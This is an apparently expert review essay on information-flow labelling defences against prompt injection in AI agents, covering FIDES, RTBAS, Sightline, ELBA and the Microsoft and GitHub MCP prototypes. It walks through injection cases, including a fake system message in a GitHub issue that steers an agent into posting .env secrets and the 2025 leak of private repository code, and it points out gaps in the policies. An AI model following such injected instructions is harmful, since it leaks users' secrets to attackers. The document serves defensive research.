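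The team's labelling also favours the result. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attack in the test could therefore arrive through a field labelled as trusted, whereas people deploying a real system have to guess in advance which fields an attacker might use.

Such a guess can miss an outsider's influence. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The amounts and dates counted as trusted, and the agent changed the password because of a large amount, without reading the untrusted description. But whoever sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could have caused the password change.

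The policies in the test were also looser than the ones above. For payments and most other consequential actions, the program checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, this policy would permit a payment to an account number taken from a forged invoice. For email and chat messages, the program allowed a call that met either policy. Its confidentiality check also refused messages containing untrusted links. The tested version left out constrained decoding, so the experiment provides no evidence about one-bit answers.

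### The cost in completed tasks

The team also measured how many user tasks each planner completed without an attack, and repeated the test with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | Basic, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
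| GPT-4o | FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1 | Basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | Basic, checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1 | FIDES, checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a higher completion rate than the basic planner with checks, by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with the unprotected planner. Averaged over the four settings, completion falls from 84% with the unprotected planner to 50% with FIDES when both use GPT-4o, and from 84% to 61% when both use o1.

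Much of the drop in completed banking tasks is intended, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior an injection attack relies on. Data-dependent tasks make up about 44% of the banking set and 43% of the Slack set, compared with 5% of the workspace set and 10% of the travel set. The basic planner did well in travel even with checks because the policies let many of the tools run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o failed some travel tasks because it mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls, and o1 made fewer of these mistakes.

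AgentDojo's completion scores include some luck. The planner that never looks at untrusted data should complete only the 18.7% of banking tasks that need no question to a quarantined model, yet it scored 57.4% with GPT-4o. In one task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and guessed that it was the only transaction on 1 January. In another, the correct behaviour was to do nothing. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that better models complete more of the tasks lost to confusion, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

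### Counting approvals instead of failures

A company worried about prompt injection may already require a person to approve every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes most of the FIDES team, points out that earlier comparisons ignored this. Those comparisons scored protected agents on what they could finish without help, but scored unprotected agents as if a person were available to approve everything. The paper proposes two measures of autonomy. Let *v* be the number of calls in a run that need a person's approval.

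- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model which policies apply to each tool and how its context is labelled. Before it looks inside a variable, the agent has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the hidden text. The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 were:

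| Agent | Completed with any number of approvals | Completed with none | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Labels save work on this measure. The basic agent completed the same tasks with labels as without them, and needed about a fifth fewer approvals. FIDES needed slightly more approvals than the basic agent with labels, partly because the total counts only completed tasks and FIDES completed more of them. This saving is a convincing argument for labels at a company that would otherwise review every action. It is a much weaker argument for people who let their agents run unsupervised, because they would notice only the refusals.

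Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also costs more. The researchers estimate that an average banking task with GPT-4o costs 0.38 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.54 cents for FIDES and 3.86 cents for Prudentia, although they had not tried to reduce the cost.

Endorsement accounts for part of the reduction in approval prompts. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. Without the endorsement, reading the email would make the context untrusted, and the user would have to approve ten separate calls. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, including an eleventh instruction that the user overlooked. Separate prompts would give the user a chance to catch that instruction, provided they were still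 reading each one. The experiment had no human participants and assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run, so it counted prompts but didn't test how well people answer them.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that runs web-browsing agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Injected text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent had no reason to read the untrusted text.

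When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask a person or search automatically for another permitted way to continue. *APPA* (2026) describes a monitor that does this search using a list of policy changes registered in advance.

### Rules that a compiler can check

FIDES needs its own code for labels, variables and policies. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, get similar protection from a programming language that already has the necessary checks. Their system, ELBA, has the model write short programs in Haskell, where each program's type specifies the kind of result it produces and the effects it may have. ELBA checks each program's type before running it. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

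For example, the developer of a public calculator specifies that the agent must return a whole number. A visitor asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both. Any Haskell program that deletes files has a type that includes input and output, which doesn't match "whole number", so ELBA rejects the program.

Types can also record where data came from. The researchers built an agent that compiles lists of academic references. Entries from the computer-science database DBLP have their own type, which only the database function can create, and the function that writes to the file accepts only entries of this type. Over 100 topics, none of the agent's 925 references was false, whereas an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002.

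ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a running label for each computation and lowers the label's integrity when the computation reads untrusted data, like Biba's low-water mark. An agent can pass a job to a sub-agent in a separate computation and get back a sealed result, which leaves the agent's own label unchanged. The sub-agent is like the quarantined model, except that it may use tools, and LIO checks each of its calls against what it has read so far.

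### Newer models and a worst-case test

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where 21 user tasks and 5 injections make 105 combinations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL as a system that plans a task separately from handling the data and tracks which values each result depends on, so that it can enforce policies when the agent calls a tool. In both systems, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 attacks even with the policy checks switched off. In the 2025 test, 60 attacks in the Slack setting succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o.

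Most of that change probably comes from better models, but the tests weren't identical. Both newer systems keep some separation between planning and untrusted data even when their checks are off, so the result doesn't show how the same models would do in an ordinary loop.

Zhou and colleagues also warn against relying on it, because AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks and real attackers adapt. They cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, a later model than the one they tested.

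Zhou and colleagues simulated successful attacks to see what would happen. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, they removed its original task and gave it only that text, so the attacker's words became its instructions. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model.

| Model | Successful injections without checks (of 735) | With checks | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
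|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 67.2% | 40.0% |

Of the 2,940 runs with checks, AgentDojo scored 29 as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked, so they counted these attacks as resisted.

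The checks reduce task completion by 23 to 33 percentage points, even with models far more capable than GPT-4o. A developer whose agent faces only crude attacks may reasonably decide that this loss is too large, given how well the models resisted without checks. The simulation can't show whether that decision is right, because it starts after an injection has worked and doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

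## Labels in Microsoft and GitHub developer tools

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on a benchmark whose data they could label by hand, but a working product has to get its labels from mail servers, code repositories and third-party tools. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* introduced a FIDES module for Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. In June, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* presented prototypes for the GitHub MCP server and for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. All of this is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Neither post has measurements, so the main evidence is the design and the published code.

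### How labels travel with a tool call

Microsoft puts the labels in `_meta`, a field in MCP messages for extra information. A server attaches a label to each result, and the agent's program sends the context's updated label with the next tool call. Clients that don't recognise the labels can ignore them, so older clients keep working with the new servers. But these clients get no protection, because the GitHub server supplies labels and leaves enforcement to the client.

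A label can cover a whole call or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent posts news of a forthcoming model to a channel in Teams, the company's chat software. The call has two labels:

| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `$` (the whole call) | Untrusted | Everyone |
| `$.arguments.content` (the message text) | Trusted | Two named users |

The names on the left are written in JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing to part of a structured message. Untrusted text may have influenced the decision to post, but the message itself came from a trusted source that only two people are allowed to read. Any part without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it.

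Servers can also use `_meta` to advertise a policy for each of their tools. This is convenient because the author of a messaging tool, for example, knows which argument holds the message text. But a hostile server could advertise a policy that allows everything, or label its own results as trusted, so someone has to decide which servers' policies and labels to accept.

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes one way for companies to restrict access to MCP servers. Administrators list the permitted servers, and since August the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and the editor VS Code have enforced the list. A malformed configuration blocks servers instead of letting them through. GitHub warns against relying on user-assigned server names, because users can change them.

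### GitHub's labelling rules

The GitHub server's labelling code has a rule for each kind of result. pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, the code's public documentation, includes these:

| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
| Log of an automated job | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
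| Published release | Trusted | Same as the repository |
| Draft release | Trusted | Private |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| Security alert | Untrusted | Private |

Some of these rules prevent easy mistakes. For example, a public repository can contain draft releases and security alerts that the public can't see, so a rule based only on the repository's visibility would leak them.

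Integrity depends on the kind of content and on whether the repository is public, regardless of who wrote the item. Files in a public repository are untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them through pull requests. If an open-source maintainer fetches a file from her own project through the MCP server, her agent's context becomes untrusted, even if she wrote the whole file. GitHub Agentic Workflows, by contrast, gives merged code its highest trust level.

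The documentation also differs from Microsoft's June post, which describes issues in private repositories as trusted. The code's stricter rule seems wiser, because employees paste customers' emails and error messages into private issues. Files in private repositories raise the same concern because they often include copies of outside software, but the code labels them as trusted.

Search results are harder to label because one search can match several repositories. GitHub gives the whole result a single label, since the agent can copy any of the items together once they are in its context. The developer gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for issue_read tool*, records a mistake in an early version of this rule. It labelled a search as public if any matched repository was public, so private matches in the same result would have counted as public too. A reviewer noticed the problem before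 the code was merged into the server. Suppose a search matches a public repository and a private one that only Alex and Priya may read. With *U* standing for everyone, the correct join is

*U* ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex, Priya}.

GitHub also changed what a confidentiality label contains. In the 11 May version, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the label held a list of readers. In the version on pkg.go.dev a week later, it held a single marker, "public" or "private". The client now looks up the readers when data is about to leave, which avoids unnecessary lookups and uses the current access list.

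If the server can't determine whether a repository is private, it omits the label. This is safe only if the client treats unlabeled data as untrusted and private. Microsoft's post doesn't specify how Copilot CLI handles unlabeled data.

### Labelling results from other servers

Most MCP servers supply no labels. Microsoft's open-source gateway sits between the agent and such a server, adds labels to the results and advertises policies for the tools. To add a server, a developer has to do three things for each tool:

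- Define the structure of the tool's results.
- Write a Python function that works out the result's label from the labels on the arguments.
- Write a policy for the tool or choose a built-in one.

Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which give agents access to mail and Teams. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain many functions.

A cheaper method uses the hints that MCP servers can already attach to their tools. One hint marks a tool as read-only, another as destructive, and a third as "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. Microsoft suggests these rules:

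| Hints on the tool | Policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only, not open-world | Allow |
| Read-only, open-world | Allow only if every argument is public |
| Destructive | Ask the user |

The second rule is needed because a web search can leak data through its search terms, much as EchoLeak did through an image address. The gateway could also label results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

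These rules work only if the hints are accurate. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. Many servers provide no hints. The specification's defaults treat their tools as high-risk, but some clients follow those defaults more strictly than others.

### Two emails and one reply

Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet, has also written. Each email's label contains its sender and recipient. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

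{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't in that set, so the program won't let the agent send him a reply without Alex's approval. This example from Microsoft has no attacker, and the check stops the leak even if the model is wrong about what Marco may know. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

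The label depends on what the agent has read, not on what the reply contains. A message telling Marco only that Alex will call him tomorrow would also need approval. So would a reply to Priya about her own figures, because the set doesn't include her either. The agent could avoid both approval prompts by handling each email in a separate context, unless Alex wanted it to compare the emails.

### The 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server

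Labels also address the 2025 attack in which a public issue made an agent reveal private code. In Microsoft's version, a stranger opens an issue in a public repository asking for a comment with information from the private repository `contoso/core`. Alex's agent handles the issue using his login, which can read both repositories. The agent fetches the private information and posts it publicly.

GitHub had already added narrower defences. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls for passwords and keys that would be sent to public repositories, and it blocks those calls unless the user chooses to proceed. In December, GitHub (2025) added a Lockdown mode that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. The check for passwords and keys doesn't catch other secrets, such as an unreleased product plan, and Lockdown mode makes an agent less useful for responding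 to strangers.

With labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and reading the private repository also marks it as private. The policy forbids an agent whose context has both labels from posting publicly, whatever the stolen text looks like. An agent that uses only public repositories, or only private ones, can work without interruption.

Copilot CLI applies policies of this kind when the user starts it with an experimental setting called `FIDES_IFC`. In June, the setting covered only selected tools from the GitHub MCP server, so a leak through another server would presumably have gone unchecked. As a separate safeguard, GitHub says, Copilot CLI asks for permission before every action.

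### A secret file and a public comment

The May post applies labels to an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a public issue about a failed build and ends it with a fake system message. The message tells the agent to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and post the contents as a reply.

1. The agent calls `read_issue`. The result is untrusted and public, and so is the context.
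2. The model follows the hidden instruction and calls `read_file`. The program allows this. The file is trusted and private, so the context becomes untrusted and private.
3. The model calls `post_comment` with the passwords in the text. The program stops the call and asks the user whether to approve it.

Microsoft explains early in the post that FIDES refuses to call `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope. The code has a different rule:

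| Tool | Setting in the code | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| `post_comment` | `max_allowed_confidentiality: "public"` | Private data |
| `write_file` | `accepts_untrusted: False` | Calls from an untrusted context |

The program stops the comment because the context is private. Without the private file, the context would still be untrusted, but the settings for `post_comment` would not prevent the call. An attacker could ignore `.env` and have the agent post a comment under the project's name that recommends a malicious download as the fix for the bug.

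The code is probably the better choice for this agent. Every comment the agent writes responds to someone's issue, so the rule in the prose would require approval for all of them. But a developer who read only the prose would expect protection that the example doesn't have.

The example is harder to interpret because its configuration also has a list called `allow_untrusted_tools`, which contains only `read_issue`. If tools missing from that list couldn't run in an untrusted context, the program would have refused to read `.env` in step 2. That call succeeds in Microsoft's walkthrough, so tools without an integrity setting apparently do run in an untrusted context, even when they aren't on the list. A developer should test this before relying on it.

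The example also switches off a default that hides untrusted text from the main model behind variables, as FIDES does.

### The channel policy, branch by branch

The June post includes a complete policy for sending a message to a Teams channel. Let *T* be the set of people in the channel, which the policy fetches from the Teams server, and *R* the set of people who may read the message. The policy computes

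missing = *T* \ *R*,

the channel members who aren't permitted readers. It then tries four branches in order and uses the first that matches.

| Branch | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context is trusted | Allow |
| 2 | missing has no members | Allow |
| 3 | missing has zero or more members | Ask the user |
| 4 | Nothing above matched | Deny |

In the example with two permitted readers, the context is untrusted. If the channel has a third member, that person is in the missing set, so branch 3 applies and the user has to approve the message.

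Branch 1 does not check who is in the channel. It applies robust declassification, which guards only against untrusted influence, so it does not stop the model's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong channel. A mail policy with the same first branch would let Alex's agent send Marco the sales figures if mail from colleagues counted as trusted. Stopping that reply requires either a stricter policy for the mail tool or treating the emails as untrusted.

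In branch 2, untrusted text may have influenced the message, but everyone in the channel is allowed to read it. Nothing leaks, although an attacker could still get the agent to post false information to Alex's colleagues in his name.

Every set has zero or more members, so the condition in branch 3 presumably checks only that the missing set exists. If the policy couldn't fetch the member list, there would be no set to count, branches 2 and 3 would both fail, and branch 4 would refuse the message.

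Rego, the language of the policy, doesn't necessarily work that way here. The policy builds *T* by collecting the user ID of each member in the list. When there is no list, Rego collects nothing and produces an empty set. The calculation becomes

∅ \ *R* = ∅,

so branch 2 matches. The policy allows the message and reports that all the channel's members may read it. The outcome depends on how the gateway handles a failed request, which Microsoft doesn't describe. If the failure stops the evaluation altogether, the policy returns no decision, and the client has to treat that as a refusal.

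Branch 2 could prevent the error by also requiring *T* to be non-empty, because a channel that someone can post to should have at least one member. A failed lookup would then lead to branch 3 and an approval prompt. Microsoft offers the policy as an example for a prototype, so the error isn't evidence of a flaw in a finished product.

### Policy engines and refusing by default

Microsoft's gateway runs this policy in a policy engine, a program that applies a set of rules to a description of a request and returns a decision. Keeping the rules in an engine lets a security team change them without rewriting the agent. Open Policy Agent is a widely used engine whose rules are written in Rego. Rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, either permit or forbid a request.

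Several companies sell gateways with such engines. Affinidi's *OPA policies* describes one that uses Regorus, the same Rego engine as Microsoft's. MuleSoft's *MCP Attribute-Based Access Control* applies Cedar rules to facts about the user, such as a subscription tier or network address. Such rules wouldn't have stopped the GitHub attack, because Alex had permission to read the private repository and comment on the public one. The engine also needs information about what the agent has read, and labels supply it.

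Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents, and name Open Policy Agent and Cedar as ways to implement it. A developer can list the calls that a task needs but can't foresee every harmful one. Refusing by default also works from the first day, whereas they recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning systems that detect unusual behaviour. However, an agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule that allows it.

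Microsoft's channel policy shows that a default refusal needs careful rules around it. The policy's default decision is "deny", but it applies only when no branch matches, and an empty member list can match branch 2. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes a safer way to handle a similar failure. If a call needs approval and the gateway can't show the user a request, the gateway denies the call.

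### Missing labels, lasting restrictions and approval prompts

Agent Framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so it allows by default. If the developer of the bug-sorting agent forgot to label the results of `read_file`, the passwords would enter the context as public data, `post_comment` would accept them, and the attack would succeed without a prompt. Microsoft lists this default among the current limitations and asks developers whether "untrusted" would be better. An untrusted default would be safer, and a developer would notice a forgotten label as soon as it blocked something. Confidentiality would need a stricter default too, since an untrusted but public label would still let the passwords out.

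A correct label can also restrict too much, because one untrusted issue affects the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it from the context. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that fade when the program shortens a long conversation. Both carry some risk, because a summary may repeat an instruction from the issue, and deleting the issue doesn't remove its influence on what the model wrote afterwards. A program that lifts the restriction would have to discard those later messages as well.

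Approval prompts are the last defence in the published examples. When the bug-sorting agent tries to post the passwords, the user sees which tool it wants to call and which label caused the block. Microsoft acknowledges that this information is coarse and doesn't fully explain the decision. The prompt in the channel policy is more useful because it lists the people who would gain access, but it identifies them by user ID, and most people wouldn't recognise a colleague from a string of 32 letters and digits. Microsoft also suggests that prompts could highlight the source of the untrusted data. Neither post includes a test of whether people make better decisions with this information.

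### Progress towards an MCP standard

GitHub has expanded its labelling code since May, and version 1.3.0 added rules for several kinds of result, including job logs, releases and security alerts. On 28 July, a new version of MCP removed sessions, so servers must now handle each request without relying on earlier ones. GitHub (2026) adapted its server before the change. Microsoft's design should fit this version well, because the client keeps the context's label and sends it with each call.

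The standard still doesn't define the labels' names or meanings. In May, GitHub's server stored its label under `ifc`, while Microsoft's June example uses `com.github.ifc/labels`. Two programs from the same project can use the same name, but a client from another company won't recognise it. Model Context Protocol recommends `_meta` for experiments, or for when one organisation runs both the client and the server.

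SEP-1913, a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI, would add standard fields that mark results as sensitive, private, from an open-world source or possibly malicious, and that record where the data came from, according to a summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. The proposal also allows each item in a search result to be marked separately. GitHub's code avoids marking items separately because a client might release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data.

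SEP-1913 was a draft in March, according to Model Context Protocol. The project's list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry is dated 5 October 2026, doesn't include it or any other proposal for labels. An interest group is discussing labels but can only make recommendations. One of its open questions, according to the project, is whether tool results should have annotations at all. Microsoft's design depends on these annotations because the same tool can return a public file on one call and a private file on the next.

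## RTBAS and tracking influence through a model

FIDES gives each model output the join of all the labels in the context, because the program can't determine which messages the output depends on. Costa and colleagues call this rule sound but possibly overly conservative. SPA, a newer design, also joins the labels of everything a model step receives. Joining all the labels causes label creep, in which restrictive labels spread to data that didn't need them. Suppose a user checks her mail and then pays her rent. The last column shows what happens if a program can correctly determine which messages each step depends on.

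| | Message | Joined labels | Labels by actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's instructions | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | User asks what mail has arrived | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | Agent calls the mail tool | Trusted | Trusted |
| 4 | Stranger's email about a conference | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | Agent's summary of the email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 6 | User asks the agent to pay the rent | Trusted | Trusted |
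| 7 | Agent looks up the landlord's account | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 8 | Account details from the user's records | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 9 | Agent asks the user to confirm the amount | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 10 | User confirms | Trusted | Trusted |

The payment tool accepts only trusted calls. Under the joined rule, everything the agent does after message 4 is untrusted, so the program blocks the payment. It would also block a calendar entry or a note to the landlord, although neither has anything to do with the conference. FIDES avoids some of this unnecessary blocking by hiding untrusted text in variables. Other researchers try to fill in the last column of the table by estimating influence.

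### How RTBAS chooses a label

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, present a design from Carnegie Mellon University whose name stands for "Robust Tool-Based Agent System". It handles each tool call as follows:

1. A screener reads the whole history and marks the messages that the next step needs.
2. The program computes ℓ, the join of the marked messages' labels.
3. It masks every message whose label is not ⊑ ℓ.
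4. The model writes its tool call from the masked history.
5. The program runs the call if ℓ ⊑ policy(tool). Otherwise it asks the user.
6. The result gets the join of ℓ and the label of the data that the tool returned.

For the rent payment, the screener should mark messages 6, 8 and 10. The label ℓ is then trusted, the program masks the stranger's email and its summary, and the payment goes through. If the user instead asks the agent to pay an invoice in the email, the screener should mark the email, which makes ℓ untrusted, and the program asks her before paying.

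RTBAS has two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the numbered messages and lists those that matter. The other uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. GPT-4o, the agent's model, doesn't expose its attention, so RTBAS runs GPT-4o's draft response through Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. A small neural network then uses the attention scores to decide whether each message matters.

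Zhong and colleagues conclude that, with masking, the screener's mistakes can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security. If the screener overlooks the email with the invoice, the model can't read that email and the task fails. If it wrongly marks the email as relevant to the rent, the user gets an unnecessary prompt.

RTBAS's screener reads the untrusted text before the program masks it, so whoever wrote it can still influence which label the screener chooses. With only trusted and untrusted labels, the leak is at most one bit per step, like a true/false answer in FIDES. RTBAS also treats unlabelled text as trusted and public, and masking doesn't help if a label is missing or wrong.

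### What the 2025 tests found

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 629 combinations of user tasks and injections from AgentDojo. The test had no person to approve tool calls, so the program skipped every call that needed approval. RTBAS stopped all attacks that violated its policies. In one workspace case, RTBAS didn't track the injection because it was in text that counted as the user's own writing.

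Under attack, the model screener reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by less than 1% compared with no defence, and the attention screener reduced it by about 3%. Without attacks, the reductions were 10% and 7.4%. The reductions were smaller under attack partly because attacks presumably also derail an undefended agent. On the Slack tasks, completion without attacks fell to 22% with the model screener and 33% with the attention screener, because many of those tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it. Estimating influence more accurately would not help with those tasks, because the website does influence what the agent does.

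The model screener also roughly doubled the cost and time of a banking task, from 1.5 cents and 4.4 seconds to 3.2 cents and 9.7 seconds. As with the FIDES tests, newer models have made the attack results mainly of historical interest.

A second test measured accidental privacy leaks in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. The paper's definitions of its two error rates are the reverse of how it uses them, so these counts follow its discussion of the results.

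| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary prompt | Tasks with a missing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask about every call | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS, model screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 | 4 |

A missing prompt generally means that the program masked private data the task needed, such as a card number for a flight, and continued without it. These misses therefore make tasks fail but don't leak secrets. The label listed exactly the right kinds of private data 70.0% of the time with the model screener and 57.3% with the attention screener, which is barely better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call reveals everything.

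### Regenerating the answer

An earlier method tests for influence after the model has answered. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about New York City's population, for which a search returns one trusted and one untrusted source. The model first answers from both. The program then measures how likely the same answer would be without the untrusted source. It accepts a less restrictive label *L*′ if

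*U*(answer | all sources) − *U*(answer | sources with labels ⊑ *L*′) ≤ λ.

Here *U* is a score that rises with the probability the model assigns to the answer, and λ is the largest drop in *U* the developer allows. If *L*′ passes, the program discards the first answer, runs the model again on only the permitted sources, and gives the new answer the label *L*′.

The second run has the same purpose as masking in RTBAS. Even if the program misjudges a source's influence, the model never reads that source when it writes the final answer. The answer may be worse, but its label remains valid, apart from the small leak through the choice of label.

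Siddiqui and colleagues measured these misjudgments with Llama 2, a model family from 2023. In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the method found it 17 times with the smaller model and 19 times with the larger. Of the labels it relaxed, 5.6% and 9.5%, respectively, left out a source that the answer needed. On questions about news articles, that share ranged from 18.6% to 30.3%, depending on the model and the search method.

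Zhong and colleagues estimate that the method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six levels. But Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the levels form a single scale, the search stops as soon as the answer's score drops too far, so six levels need at most five comparisons. The objection about the number of calls is stronger for labels that are sets of readers, because many of those sets can't be ranked.

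The method also lets a trusted source endorse an untrusted one by repeating it. The researchers present this as a benefit, which it is when an administrator has checked the claim. But a trusted colleague would also endorse a stranger's email by forwarding it unread.

### Dropping labels without hiding the text

A faster approach avoids a second run by keeping the model's original answer and removing the labels of inputs that seem not to have affected it. However, if it misses a stranger's influence on the answer, the answer gets a trusted label.

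*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that attention weights can't rule out an input's influence on the output. Part of a model can give an input a high attention weight without using it, or give almost no weight to an input that determines the answer. In the paper's example, changing an input reverses the output even though the weight on that input is about two billionths.

Other signals of influence fail in different ways. *GIF* (2026), which warns that heuristic screeners can miss influence, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input. But Xu and colleagues show that this sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, even if the input determined that answer. Removing an input and comparing the outputs fails when the context contains a second copy of that input.

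Their tool, Sightline, therefore offers a statistical guarantee. It scores each input from the attention it receives, using a formula learned from labelled examples. To set the cut-off, the researchers take *n* groups of related programs and draw one known influence from each. For a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, *k* is 10, so Sightline drops a label only if the input scores below the tenth-lowest known influence. A new influence then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below that cut-off, provided it comes from the same population as the examples.

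In tests on four open models, Sightline missed about 1% of influences and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt RTBAS's attention screener, which removed 14.7% to 29.4% when calibrated to the same miss rate. At its usual setting, the rebuilt screener detected only 42% to 77% of the cases in which the output copied a unique planted value word for word. The tests used single model calls in ordinary programs, and the rebuilt screener may be weaker than the original. Still, a screener that misses this much needs the masking that RTBAS adds.

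The researchers also tested Sightline on AgentDojo, using a small Qwen3-8B agent and a permitted miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like that of FIDES still stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, and nobody had adapted the attacks to Sightline.

The main argument for accepting some misses is that strict labels also fail in practice, because they add to approval fatigue. Halving the number of unnecessary labels should reduce the number of prompts. But the 1% miss rate is an average over ordinary cases. An attacker can reword an email until its score falls below the cut-off, and the guarantee doesn't cover such inputs. Misses also accumulate without an attacker. If a run contains 50 independent influences, each with a 1% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss is about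 39%.

The joined rule is also wrong less often than the rent example suggests. In Xu and colleagues' collection of programs, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, though long agent conversations presumably contain more irrelevant text. A statistical label seems good enough for deciding which calls a reviewer should see first, but not for allowing a payment without review.

### Following influence through paraphrase and memory

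Estimates of influence are less risky in an audit, where a miss leaves a gap in the report and doesn't authorise an action. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe, examines an agent's log after the run. It looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls and compares the source's text with the call in four ways:

- It searches for a random marker that it added to the source.
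- It looks for partly copied text.
- It compares the meaning of the two texts, which can catch a paraphrase.
- It repeats that comparison for small pieces of the source, so that one hostile paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

If all four find nothing, NeuroTaint prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral text. This step is meant to catch a source that changes which tool the agent uses without supplying any of the words in the call.

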